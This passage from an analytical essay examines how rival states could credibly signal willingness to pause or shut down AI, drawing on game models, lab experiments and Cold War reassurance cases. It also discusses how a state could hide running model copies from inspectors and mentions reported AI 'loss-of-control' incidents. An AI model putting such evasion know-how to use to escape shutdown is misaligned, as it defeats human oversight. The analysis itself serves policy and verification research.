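Low costs made a threat more believable only when they were reducible, meaning the country could recover them. Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did no better than none. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal weak resolve, because observers notice that the state could have accepted a higher cost. High costs clearly helped in the sunk, tied-hands and reducible groups, but the difference between a high installment cost and none could have been due to chance.

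High reducible costs and high tied-hands costs ended with almost the same rating, so the results do not show that reducible costs are the best choice. Reducible costs improved credibility so much partly because the version without any cost had the lowest rating of the four, which may reflect how people read the wording. The respondents were also judging an imaginary threat, and people may find it easier to believe that a state will fight than that it will hold back.

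Politicians also seem to take such signals seriously. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved members of the Israeli Knesset thought a state was. That study also concerned resolve, so it doesn't show whether legislators would respond the same way to a signal of restraint.

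### When one side expects overwhelming power

Patell and Guest examine whether the four kinds of cost would still work if one state were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They assume that the United States builds powerful AI, and ask how it could convince its rivals that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". A rival that expects to be trampled may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They do not ask how the United States could show that it was ready to stop.

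Their model has three steps:

1. The first state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c.
3. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive state gains V from doing so, while a restrained one gains nothing. The rival's loss is greater than c.

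Sunk costs cannot make a signal of restraint believable in this model. If, to use invented values, war costs a state c = 4 and the prize is worth V = 10, a restrained state will accept a cost of up to 4 for a signal that prevents the war, because avoiding the war is all it gains. An aggressive state will accept up to 14, because it avoids the same war and can then take the prize. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state therefore deters the restrained state too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

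Tied hands and reducible costs can do better because they lower the payoff from exploitation. If a state would lose at least V (here 10) by breaking its promise, even an aggressive state is better off keeping it. Both types then send the signal and hold back, and the rival has no reason to attack.

The rival still doesn't learn which type it faces, because both types have sent the same signal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even though the signal has worked. Patell and Guest find that tied hands reveal a state's type only if the aggressive state is also so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather accept a war now than bind itself. It might fear this because its rival could catch up.

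A large enough penalty is hard to find because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A signal sent today has to restrain a state that will later be much more powerful. If AI makes the economy many times larger, a deposit that seems enormous now may seem trivial when the state wants to break its promise. Foreign governments may also lose the ability to punish the state, and its own voters may not care about a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seems to benefit them. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still do some damage to the state's reputation, which might matter to a state that would rather be admired than rule by force, but they think this would probably not be enough.

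Reducible costs don't depend on voters or foreign opinion. A third party could hold a state's valuable assets and return them only if the state kept its promise. But the state might wait until it got the assets back and then exploit its advantage, or use its new power to seize them. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in a country the state does not control, while the state keeps using them remotely, to remove the temptation to wait. That country might be able to seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its promise.

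Their type shift problem is that what a state wants can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders may become more ambitious as they gain power. If a rival would lose 4 in a war and 40 if a restrained state turned aggressive and exploited its advantage, it will attack once it sees more than a 10 percent chance of that happening.

Patell and Guest present this calculation as a reason tied hands can fail, but it applies better to signals that work by revealing what a state wants. If the penalty for breaking a promise is larger than the prize, a state that later turns aggressive still has reason to hold back. The penalty would fail to deter new leaders only if they valued the prize so much more, or cared so much less about the penalty, that breaking the promise became worthwhile.

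A state could avoid both problems by making exploitation impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build only AI systems that could not help with an attack. Its rival would then have to confirm that the systems it knew about had this limit and that no others existed. Confirming that there are no others is especially hard.

These are the model's hardest conditions, because the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be much less sure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, only slightly above the 10 percent at which the rival would attack. Lowering the last of the three chances below 40 percent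 would bring the risk under that threshold. That takes evidence only a little more than 1.5 times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an aggressive one. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case a promise would have to hold only until the rival caught up.

### Which of these problems apply to a shutdown

A fixed cost could separate the two types in the AI pause example but not in Patell and Guest's model. The difference comes from how much each type gains by being believed.

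| Example | Gain for a willing or restrained state | Gain for a racing or aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| AI pause, with C = 1.5 against C = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Lasting AI shutdown, with C = 3 against C = 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| Patell and Guest's model, with c = 4 and V = 10 | 4 | 14 |

The first two rows show gains when the rival is willing, so mistrust reduces both columns by the same factor. The last row uses a different scale, so its values are comparable only with each other.

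In Patell and Guest's model, both types want equally to avoid the same war, so a prize of any size gives the aggressive state the larger gain. In the AI examples, a willing state fears the race more than a racing state does, so it gains more from ending it. The prize is also limited, since a racing state that exploits its rival's pause wins only 68 percent of the time and still runs a 15 percent risk of losing control when it does.

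But if the racing state in the pause example valued a safe win about 1.8 times as highly as the willing state did, its gain from being believed would also reach 0.30, and no fixed cost would then distinguish the two states. A leader who expected AI to bring permanent dominance might well value winning that much.

A trial pause works better against an ambitious rival, as long as the prize is already within reach during the trial. The more a state cares about winning, the more it loses by pausing, which discourages a racing state from copying a willing one. This protection fails if the prize comes only later. In the example where the trial pause is half as important as the main decision and trust is 10 percent, a racing state would start to copy the willing one if it expected a safe win to be worth about 2.3 times as much after the trial as during it. This is another form of the power shift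 problem. Early pauses may reveal most while both sides still expect them to affect who wins, and less if everybody thinks the decisive period lies ahead.

Two states that both shut down their AI may avoid part of the power shift problem. Patell and Guest assume that one state will gain overwhelming power unless its rival attacks. After a joint shutdown, a state could gain such power only by secretly keeping systems running or by restarting too quickly for the other to respond. The size of the penalty needed for cheating therefore depends on how far a cheat could get before the other side noticed.

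The type shift problem applies more directly to a shutdown. A president who sincerely prefers that both sides stop can show this with an act that a president who wanted to race would be unlikely to take, but a successor may prefer to race. The act would still be good evidence about the first president, but the rival would have to decide how long to rely on it. A promise that later leaders could not break without serious consequences would last longer, but the rival would learn less from it about what any of the leaders wanted.

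## Has reassurance worked in experiments and between nuclear rivals?

In theory, two states that would honour a joint halt can prove it to each other by taking a risk that a state intent on racing would refuse. But leaders may not reason as the theory assumes, and a frightened government may dismiss even a good signal. Researchers have used laboratory experiments to study how people respond to such signals. During the Cold War, each superpower sometimes held back first and waited to see what the other would do.

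### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each one either willing or racing. The chance that a player was willing, which both players knew, was one third, one half or two thirds. The second round paid as follows:

| Outcome for one player | Willing | Racing |
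|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player exploits the other's cooperation | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates alone | $0 | $0 |

The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, which set that round's stakes. Between rounds, players guessed the other player's type for a 50-cent prize and said how sure they were. Each session ran for 24 to 43 games, so most players had plenty of practice.

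The signals worked as Kydd described. At the lowest stakes, willing players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, but at the highest stakes they made nearly 85 percent. If about half of all players were willing, cooperation at the highest stakes was between five and six times as likely to come from a willing player as from a racing one. That would persuade the government with a trust threshold of 0.30 in the earlier example, but it would be far from enough for the one with a threshold of 0.79.

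Players raised their trust more after a more expensive signal. But willing players also sent expensive signals less often, because they feared being exploited. As a result, two willing players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

Even then, two willing players usually failed to cooperate. With all levels of trust combined, their best rate of second-round cooperation was just over 40 percent. It reached 54 percent when both players knew there was a two-thirds chance that the other was willing. These payoffs give a trust threshold of one half, so players who began with two-thirds trust should not have needed a signal. When the chance was one third, two willing players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

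Kydd's claim that even deeply distrustful states can reassure each other therefore did not hold up well in practice. This may be partly because a narrower range of first steps works when trust is low.

Much of the shortfall came from excessive caution. Willing players held back 43 percent of the time when they would have done better by cooperating first. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for holding back. Some players may have disliked risk, but those who held back also learned less from what they saw. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points when the other player cooperated, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated.

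Practice did not change this behaviour. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people bring a habit of assuming the worst to the game, whose rules do not require it. A willing player who expects to meet such pessimists has less reason to go first.

### Matching the other side, or going first

A cautious government might prefer to match its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and continuing if it continues. Plous tested this approach in an experiment. Some subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual disarmament but misjudge each other. Their opponent followed one of two strategies. "Status Quo" was plain matching, while "Disarmament Initiatives" began with a period of unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching.

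Plain matching kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. This can happen even when both players are willing to cooperate, because once they are competing, each copies the other's last hostile move and neither sees a reason to change. Starting with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

A rival's response to a first step can therefore help show whether the two sides are in a perceptual dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In his 1993 article, Plous suggested that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma. Without the time limit, a state in a prisoner's dilemma would keep holding back for a rival that only wanted to exploit it.

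The psychologist Charles Osgood had published a more detailed plan of this kind in 1962, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Under GRIT, one state takes a series of conciliatory steps without first negotiating an agreement. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security. The state publicly announces each step in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy and invites the rival to respond in some way. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or tensions rise elsewhere. The state can take larger steps later if the rival reciprocates, but it always keeps its ability to answer an attack.

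President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and by August the two superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty banning them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, so Osgood's approach does not fully explain the treaty.

### The tests of Osgood's plan

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues tested the plan with 30-turn prisoner's dilemma games. The other player was a programme or a stand-in for the experimenter, and followed a fixed strategy.

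Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested four strategies on 32 groups and 32 individuals. One player used GRIT, stating its general intention, announcing specific moves and sometimes retaliating when exploited. A second made deceptive announcements, a third copied the subject's last move without comment (tit-for-tat), and a fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. The group result is relevant to governments, which usually decide in groups.

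GRIT also worked when it left the initiator open to exploitation. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 subjects chose before, after or at the same time as the other player. Those who chose second could see a cooperative move and then exploit it, but they still cooperated more with a GRIT player than with one who cooperated half the time.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. The other player cooperated half the time for ten turns, then switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both kinds of subject became more cooperative only in response to GRIT. The competitors also thought people were more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Officials who think their own country should try to win may likewise be the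 quickest to assume that the rival wants to win.

Constant cooperation probably did poorly because subjects could exploit it without penalty. An earlier experiment, *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game* (1973), supports this explanation. Subjects cooperated most with an opponent that retaliated mildly, less with one that retaliated harshly, and least with one that never retaliated. The gaps grew as the games went on.

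The experiments show less clearly how long the benefit lasts. In the last ten turns, the other player always cooperated and stopped making announcements, whatever its earlier strategy. GRIT's advantage disappeared near the end of the 1978 games but persisted in 1979. In 1978, steady cooperation may eventually have won over the subjects who had faced other strategies. If so, announcements would mainly make cooperation start sooner.

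Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between countries. Both kinds of research supported generally matching what the other side does, while taking unilateral cooperative steps to break a deadlock.

The subjects in these games faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and many still cooperated because the game was repeated and the other player might retaliate. Their cooperation therefore does not show that they were willing players in the sense used here. Similarly, a government whose rival responds well to GRIT has learned that the rival will hold back when they interact repeatedly and cheating might bring retaliation. It may still know little about what the rival would do if cheating once could give it a decisive advantage.

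### What students playing for small sums cannot show

In the second round of Yoder and Haynes's game, a player who trusted the wrong person ended up with 33 cents less than if they had held back, while a leader who makes the same mistake might lose a war. The higher stakes may make leaders more cautious than students, so the experiments could overstate how easily reassurance works. Yoder and Haynes accept that leaders may also behave more rationally than the students did, because they have more experience and expert advice. Overall, the experiments could either overstate or understate how easily reassurance works between leaders.

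The experiments also leave out some of the hardest problems that governments face. Players knew their own payoffs, and in Yoder and Haynes's game they also knew the exact probability that the other player was willing. They saw without error whether the other player had cooperated. A government may see no activity at a rival's test site and not know whether the rival has stopped testing or is preparing a new series. The rival's government may also contain several groups that want different things, whereas a programmed opponent follows one policy.

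Experiments published in 1984 resembled an arms race more closely by letting players request inspections of each other's weapons, refuse inspections of their own, or launch surprise attacks. Players used the inspections to communicate their intentions, but also to deceive. Some attacked out of fear even when they had virtually no chance of success. They did so in a game where nobody could be hurt, so we shouldn't assume that governments will stay calmer in a real crisis.

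### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The United States gave up biological weapons entirely, but American officials did not think they were losing much. The weapons were hard to control and slow to act, and the country could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that continued American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States might have made the same decision even if it had been determined to win the arms race.

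Moscow could check only some of it. The United States destroyed its stocks openly and converted part of its main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. But Soviet inspectors had no right to search the country for other laboratories, and much of the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons.

The announcement helped diplomats agree on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned these weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in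 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had only hidden their work better. Some historians think an American deception operation strengthened this suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons research. People in the Soviet programme also had an interest in believing that the Americans were cheating, since this justified their jobs.

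Soviet leaders may therefore have misread a sincere act, or they may have wanted an advantage in biological weapons whatever the Americans did. Better inspections might have corrected the first problem, but the second would have required inspections in the Soviet Union. The United States suffered little from stopping alone because it still had its nuclear weapons, so Nixon could risk being wrong about how Moscow would respond.

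### Gorbachev stops nuclear testing

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would continue the moratorium if the United States also stopped testing. He extended it several times, although the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

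Soviet scientists went without tests for more than 18 months, which delayed their work on new warheads. But the Soviet Union kept every weapon it had and could resume testing at short notice.

Other countries could detect most underground explosions with seismometers, which record earthquakes. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences also let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

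The moratorium followed Osgood's plan closely. Gorbachev announced it in advance, invited the United States to join and, though the United States did not reciprocate, continued it for far longer than he had first promised. Yet the Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda. American officials said that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and so could stop without losing much. A racing state could indeed have copied the moratorium with little harm to its weapons program, at least for the first few months.

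Disbelief was only one reason the United States kept testing. The administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and those reasons would have applied even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely. The moratorium could not have persuaded a government that preferred continuing its own tests to ending all testing.

It did have some later effects. American and Soviet scientists had shown that they could monitor a test site together, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites. By 1990 they had agreed on new ways to verify two older treaties that limited the size of underground tests.

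### Half a million fewer soldiers

Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years without waiting for the West to do the same. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband them. The cuts in Europe would include 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

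These cuts gave up more of what an aggressive state would want. NATO had long feared a sudden attack led by Soviet tanks. As well as cutting tanks, Gorbachev promised to withdraw the units trained to cross rivers and land assault troops. A state that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those forces most. The Soviet Union could still defend itself with its remaining troops and nuclear weapons, so it was not risking its survival.

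Western governments could check much of this by using satellites to count tanks and watch bases empty. Soviet officials also invited foreign journalists to see some units leave. An agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986 had already given each side limited rights to inspect the other's military activities.

The size of the cuts surprised American experts. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's senior analyst of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted them a week earlier. His office had struggled to get even a forecast of a cut of 50,000 to 60,000 past sceptical colleagues. This suggests that many experts thought a hostile Soviet Union would be very unlikely to make such a large cut.

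President George H. W. Bush, who took office the next month, was not yet convinced and began a long review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev hoped to divide the Western alliance. Bush became more confident during 1989, as the Soviet troops left and Moscow let the Communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in its army. In November 1990, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe and gave each side the right to inspect the other's forces.

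### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those intended for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin promised more in January 1992.

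The two sides withdrew many thousands of warheads, but they no longer needed most of them. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, and short-range American missiles in Germany could have hit little except Germany and countries that were no longer enemies. Bush also wanted Soviet nuclear weapons back in secure storage quickly, because an attempted coup in Moscow in August had raised fears about who would control them if the Soviet Union broke apart.

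Neither government arranged inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Russia still has a large stock of tactical nuclear weapons. Even so, both sides acted much faster than they could have negotiated and ratified a treaty.

Trust was already high, so reassurance was not the main reason for this success. The two presidents had signed a treaty in July to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Each now wanted the other's tactical weapons out of the field more than he wanted to keep his own, and each had good reason to think the other felt the same. When two sides are already willing to act and each knows the other is too, an announcement can be enough to coordinate them.

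### Signals, economic weakness or personal contact

Three of the four cases involve Gorbachev, so a lot depends on why the West came to trust him. Kydd explains the end of the Cold War partly through costly signals. In his later book, he identifies the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as the first important signal. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each country watched the other's work.

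Another explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. Its economy had almost stopped growing, and its armed forces used a much larger share of national output than America's. Notes from meetings of the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, support this. In October 1986, Gorbachev told his colleagues that without an agreement they would be drawn into an arms race they would lose, because the country was already at the limit of its abilities.

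A state that stops competing because it is weak may start again once it recovers. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, argued in a November 1987 memorandum that Gorbachev still wanted a modern economy in order to increase Soviet military power. On that view, Gorbachev was seeking only a pause. Arms cuts helped to ease this doubt because, whatever their motive, they reduced the Soviet Union's ability to attack, and reversing them would have taken years and a great deal of money.

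Personal contact also mattered. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times while Reagan was president. George Shultz, the American secretary of state and a trained economist, discussed economic reform at length with Gorbachev. After signing the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the visit had shown how much the human factor counted in international politics. He also thought Soviet reforms were weakening the Western image of his country as an enemy.

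The archives support a combination of the three. Economic trouble helps explain why Moscow wanted to end the arms race. The treaties and troop cuts gave Western leaders something they could check, and the meetings helped them interpret what they saw. No record shows what would have happened without one of these. Gorbachev's own beliefs also mattered, since earlier Soviet leaders had kept building weapons despite a slowing economy.

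### Reform at home as a signal abroad

Many Western leaders began to trust Gorbachev because of what he did inside the Soviet Union. In December 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Shultz wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. The government also let many more Soviet Jews emigrate, allowed newspapers and films to criticise the past and legalised some private business.

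Jack Matlock, an adviser to Reagan who became ambassador to Moscow in 1987, thought Soviet progress on human rights did more than anything else to convince Shultz that he and the Soviet foreign minister had compatible goals. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, saw the reforms as a promising sign for arms negotiations. In May 1988, Matlock read Gorbachev's plans for political reform and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. Days later, Reagan said in Red Square that when he called the country an "evil empire", he had been talking about another era.

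Scholars have recently extended Kydd's model to explain why a frightened state might dare to send this kind of signal. A government that cuts its weapons depends heavily on what its rival does next. It has less to fear from exploitation if it frees a dissident or legalises private business, because most of the benefits and drawbacks of those steps don't depend on the rival.

Suppose that cooperating together is worth 1 to a willing state, that neither side gains anything if both compete, and that being exploited costs the state 0.9. If the state cuts its weapons and its rival does not, it gets −0.9. Now suppose that only 30 percent of its payoff from a domestic reform depends on the rival. Even if the rival responds as badly as possible, the reform is worth

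0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = 0.43.

A willing state also loses a little, say 0.1, if it chooses the hostile option unnecessarily. With these values, reform is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as the rival's behaviour determines less than 55 percent of the payoff. Below that level, the state can also make a bold reform, whereas it might risk only a very small first step in cutting arms.

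The reform must still be one that a racing state would dislike making. Gates's doubt applies to the economic reforms, because a Soviet leader who wanted to compete again later might also have legalised private business to strengthen the economy. He would have had less reason to free critics who might oppose his foreign policy or to give up control of the press, so those steps were better evidence than the economic reforms.

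Reforms can reassure a foreign government without being liberal. In May 1961, General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea. American officials did not trust him, and in one report, intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. Officials waited while his government suppressed Communists and reorganised the economy. By October, the American ambassador thought the new government offered much hope, and Park visited the White House the next month. His crackdown reassured American officials because it suggested that he shared their main aim of resisting Communism.

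However, South Korea was an ally that depended on American protection, so the case provides little evidence about rivals. The Soviet evidence is more relevant. The memoirs and government records show that American and British officials took the reforms seriously, some of them before the INF Treaty. But the reforms overlapped with missile negotiations, a gradual withdrawal from Afghanistan and meetings between leaders, so these sources can't show how much trust the reforms alone would have built.

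### Which signals the rival believed

| Act | Would an aggressive state have missed what it gave up? | Could the rival check? | How the rival read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Probably not much | Only partly | Officials in the Soviet programme thought it was a trick |
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Somewhat, but it could soon resume | Mostly | The Reagan administration called it propaganda |
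| Troop cuts, 1988 | Yes, especially the tanks | Mostly | Doubts faded during 1989 |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Not much by then | Hardly at all | Moscow answered within eight days |

Rivals did not always believe a signal they could easily check. The United States could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing but still thought Gorbachev was making propaganda. Checks were not always necessary either. By 1991, the two sides trusted each other enough to withdraw nuclear weapons without inspections.

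Gorbachev's troop cuts were the most persuasive act to rivals who were still suspicious. They removed forces that an aggressive state would have wanted and could not quickly replace. They also followed evidence from other areas, including human rights, elections and the destruction of missiles. A racing government might have faked one of these, but faking all of them together would have been much harder and more expensive. If Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts in 1985, they might have looked like a trick.

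We should be careful about drawing a rule from four cases. They all involve the same two countries, and the last three took place within about six years, under one unusual Soviet leader. Historians also write most about initiatives that seem to have changed history. Suppose states made 20 serious attempts at reassurance and 5 worked. If historians wrote about 4 of the successes and 2 of the failures, a reader would think reassurance worked two thirds of the time, when it actually worked a quarter of the time.

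NIPP searched the nuclear record more broadly and found almost no such successes. The 1991 withdrawals are an exception, but they came when the rivalry was nearly over.

Success can also be hard to recognise at the time. In the 1970s, many people in the West saw the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as a success for disarmament, and only a small circle in Moscow knew that the reassurance was false.

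## Which acts would show that a rival is ready to switch its AI off?

Gorbachev's troop cuts reassured the West partly because the Soviet Union would have needed years to rebuild the divisions it disbanded. But engineers can restart an AI system within hours, so a state that switches off a data centre because it wants both sides to stop will look much like one that plans to switch it back on next week.

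### Why a visible halt may mean little

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determines how the model behaves. The file survives when engineers switch the model off. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and can be copied in under half an hour over a network connection of ten gigabits per second. Engineers also save their progress during training, so they can resume a halted run from the last saved point. A state could offer to delete the weights, but inspectors could not be sure that it had kept no copy.

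Training is harder to hide than running a finished model. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a training run on 10,000 of them needs about 14 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But 32 of these chips have enough memory to run one copy of a two-terabyte model, and together they draw about 45 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. One copy can't do the work of thousands, but a state that claimed to have switched everything off could easily hide it.

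A company may also stop for reasons unrelated to restraint. Even one determined to win would stop to fix a fault in the training run, wait for better chips, or protect its weights from thieves before training something more valuable.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seems to have been the first to apply the idea of costly signals to AI. One of its examples was Anthropic, which finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after a competitor had brought out a comparable product. By waiting, Anthropic gave up early customers and publicity that a company in a hurry would have wanted. But the delay was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do later, since by 2026 it was one of the leaders of the AI race.

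The three authors warned that signals can confuse some audiences, and that the openness they require can conflict with privacy and security. They recommended that governments practise signalling in exercises with competitors as well as allies. Daniels returned to the subject that December in an op-ed on President Biden's executive order on AI. The op-ed emphasised the need for clear signals, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so a foreign government that had taken it as evidence of lasting American caution would have had to reconsider.

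### Eight possible signals compared

A good signal imposes a burden that a rival willing to switch off its AI can bear but a racing rival can't. It must also be visible to the other side and hard to undo.

| Act | Cost to a willing rival | Cost to a racing rival that imitates it | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed halt by one side | Lost time, and danger if the other side continues | High if it really stops, low if it moves the work | Low without inspection | Restart within hours or days |
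| Powering down a named data centre under inspection | Lost use of the site, and some loss of secrecy | High, unless it has spare or hidden capacity | High at that site, none elsewhere | Quick restart, but inspectors would see it |
| Rehearsed shutdown with observers | A short interruption | About the same | High during the rehearsal | Complete, since the systems come back on |
| Published pledge to stop if the other side does | Very little | Very little until the other side accepts | High for the words, low for the intention | Easy to withdraw |
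| Prompt disclosure of loss-of-control incidents | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Similar, plus pressure to slow down | Low for anything it leaves out | Permanent for past incidents, but it can stop reporting new ones |
| Outside evaluators inside the laboratory | Disruption and a risk of leaks | Higher, because it has plans to hide | Depends on access and freedom to publish | It can send them away, but others would notice |
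| Limits built into chips | Development costs and lost flexibility | High, if it has no other chips | Potentially high, but the technology isn't ready | Hard for chips that have the limits |
| Assets in escrow | Little, if it keeps its promise | The whole deposit, if it breaks its promise | High | Only with the custodian's consent |

A pledge is the easiest act to copy, and a badly chosen condition can make it almost meaningless. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a technology blog, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post argued that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. A pledge that named one rival, a date and the systems it covered would be easier to test, because that rival could accept it.

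A rehearsed shutdown would show that a government is able to switch off its AI, which its rival may reasonably doubt. Observers could time the shutdown, find out which hospitals or power grids depended on the systems, and see whether private companies obeyed the order. But the rehearsal would be weak evidence that the government is willing to switch its AI off for good, because a state that planned to keep racing would lose the same few hours and would also get to practise restarting.

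Disclosing loss-of-control incidents can persuade the rival that AI is more dangerous than it thought, which in the earlier models makes the rival more willing to stop. Disclosure can also be expensive. In November, California sued OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company that expects lawsuits has reason to keep such incidents quiet, so volunteering them is some evidence of good faith. However, a state that is still racing might publicise its accidents to frighten its rival into stopping.

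Limits built into chips could outlast a change of government. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would enforce agreed rules on the chip itself, but they cite an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop. Existing chips would lack these limits, so a racing state could keep using those chips.

A racing state should in theory lose more from a timed halt than a willing one, as in the trial pause worked out earlier. This is true only if the racing state really stops, so the halt needs inspectors to be convincing. The strongest candidates are closing a data centre under inspection, letting in outside evaluators and putting chips in escrow, because each makes a racing state give up something real or risk exposure.

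### Switching off a data centre under inspection

No two rivals have yet done this for AI, but the procedure could borrow from arms control:

1. The state names a site and says when it will close and for how long.
2. Inspectors from the rival or a neutral country count the AI chips, seal the equipment and attach meters to the power supply.
3. Operators stop the work and cut the power to the chips while the inspectors watch.
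4. The inspectors and meters stay until the closure ends. If anyone restarts the chips, power use jumps at once.

How much the state loses by closing data centres depends on what else it owns. Suppose it has ten equal data centres, each running at 80 percent of capacity. It can close two without losing any work, because the other eight can take over that work by running at full capacity. If it closes a third centre, it loses an eighth of its work.

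Hidden capacity weakens the signal in the same way. In the earlier pause example, no fixed sacrifice could distinguish a willing state from a racing one if the racing state gave up less than about 59 percent of what the willing state did. If both states valued the paused work equally, a racing state that could move more than about 41 percent of it to hidden chips would find the signal worth copying.

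A state could make its closure more convincing by shutting its largest site, since engineers would struggle to spread a training run designed for one huge cluster of chips over many small ones. A racing state would therefore lose the run it cared about most. But foreign inspectors would also see the site's power and cooling equipment, and what they learned would help anyone planning sabotage. Neutral inspectors would reduce this danger if both sides trusted them.

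### Evaluators inside the laboratory

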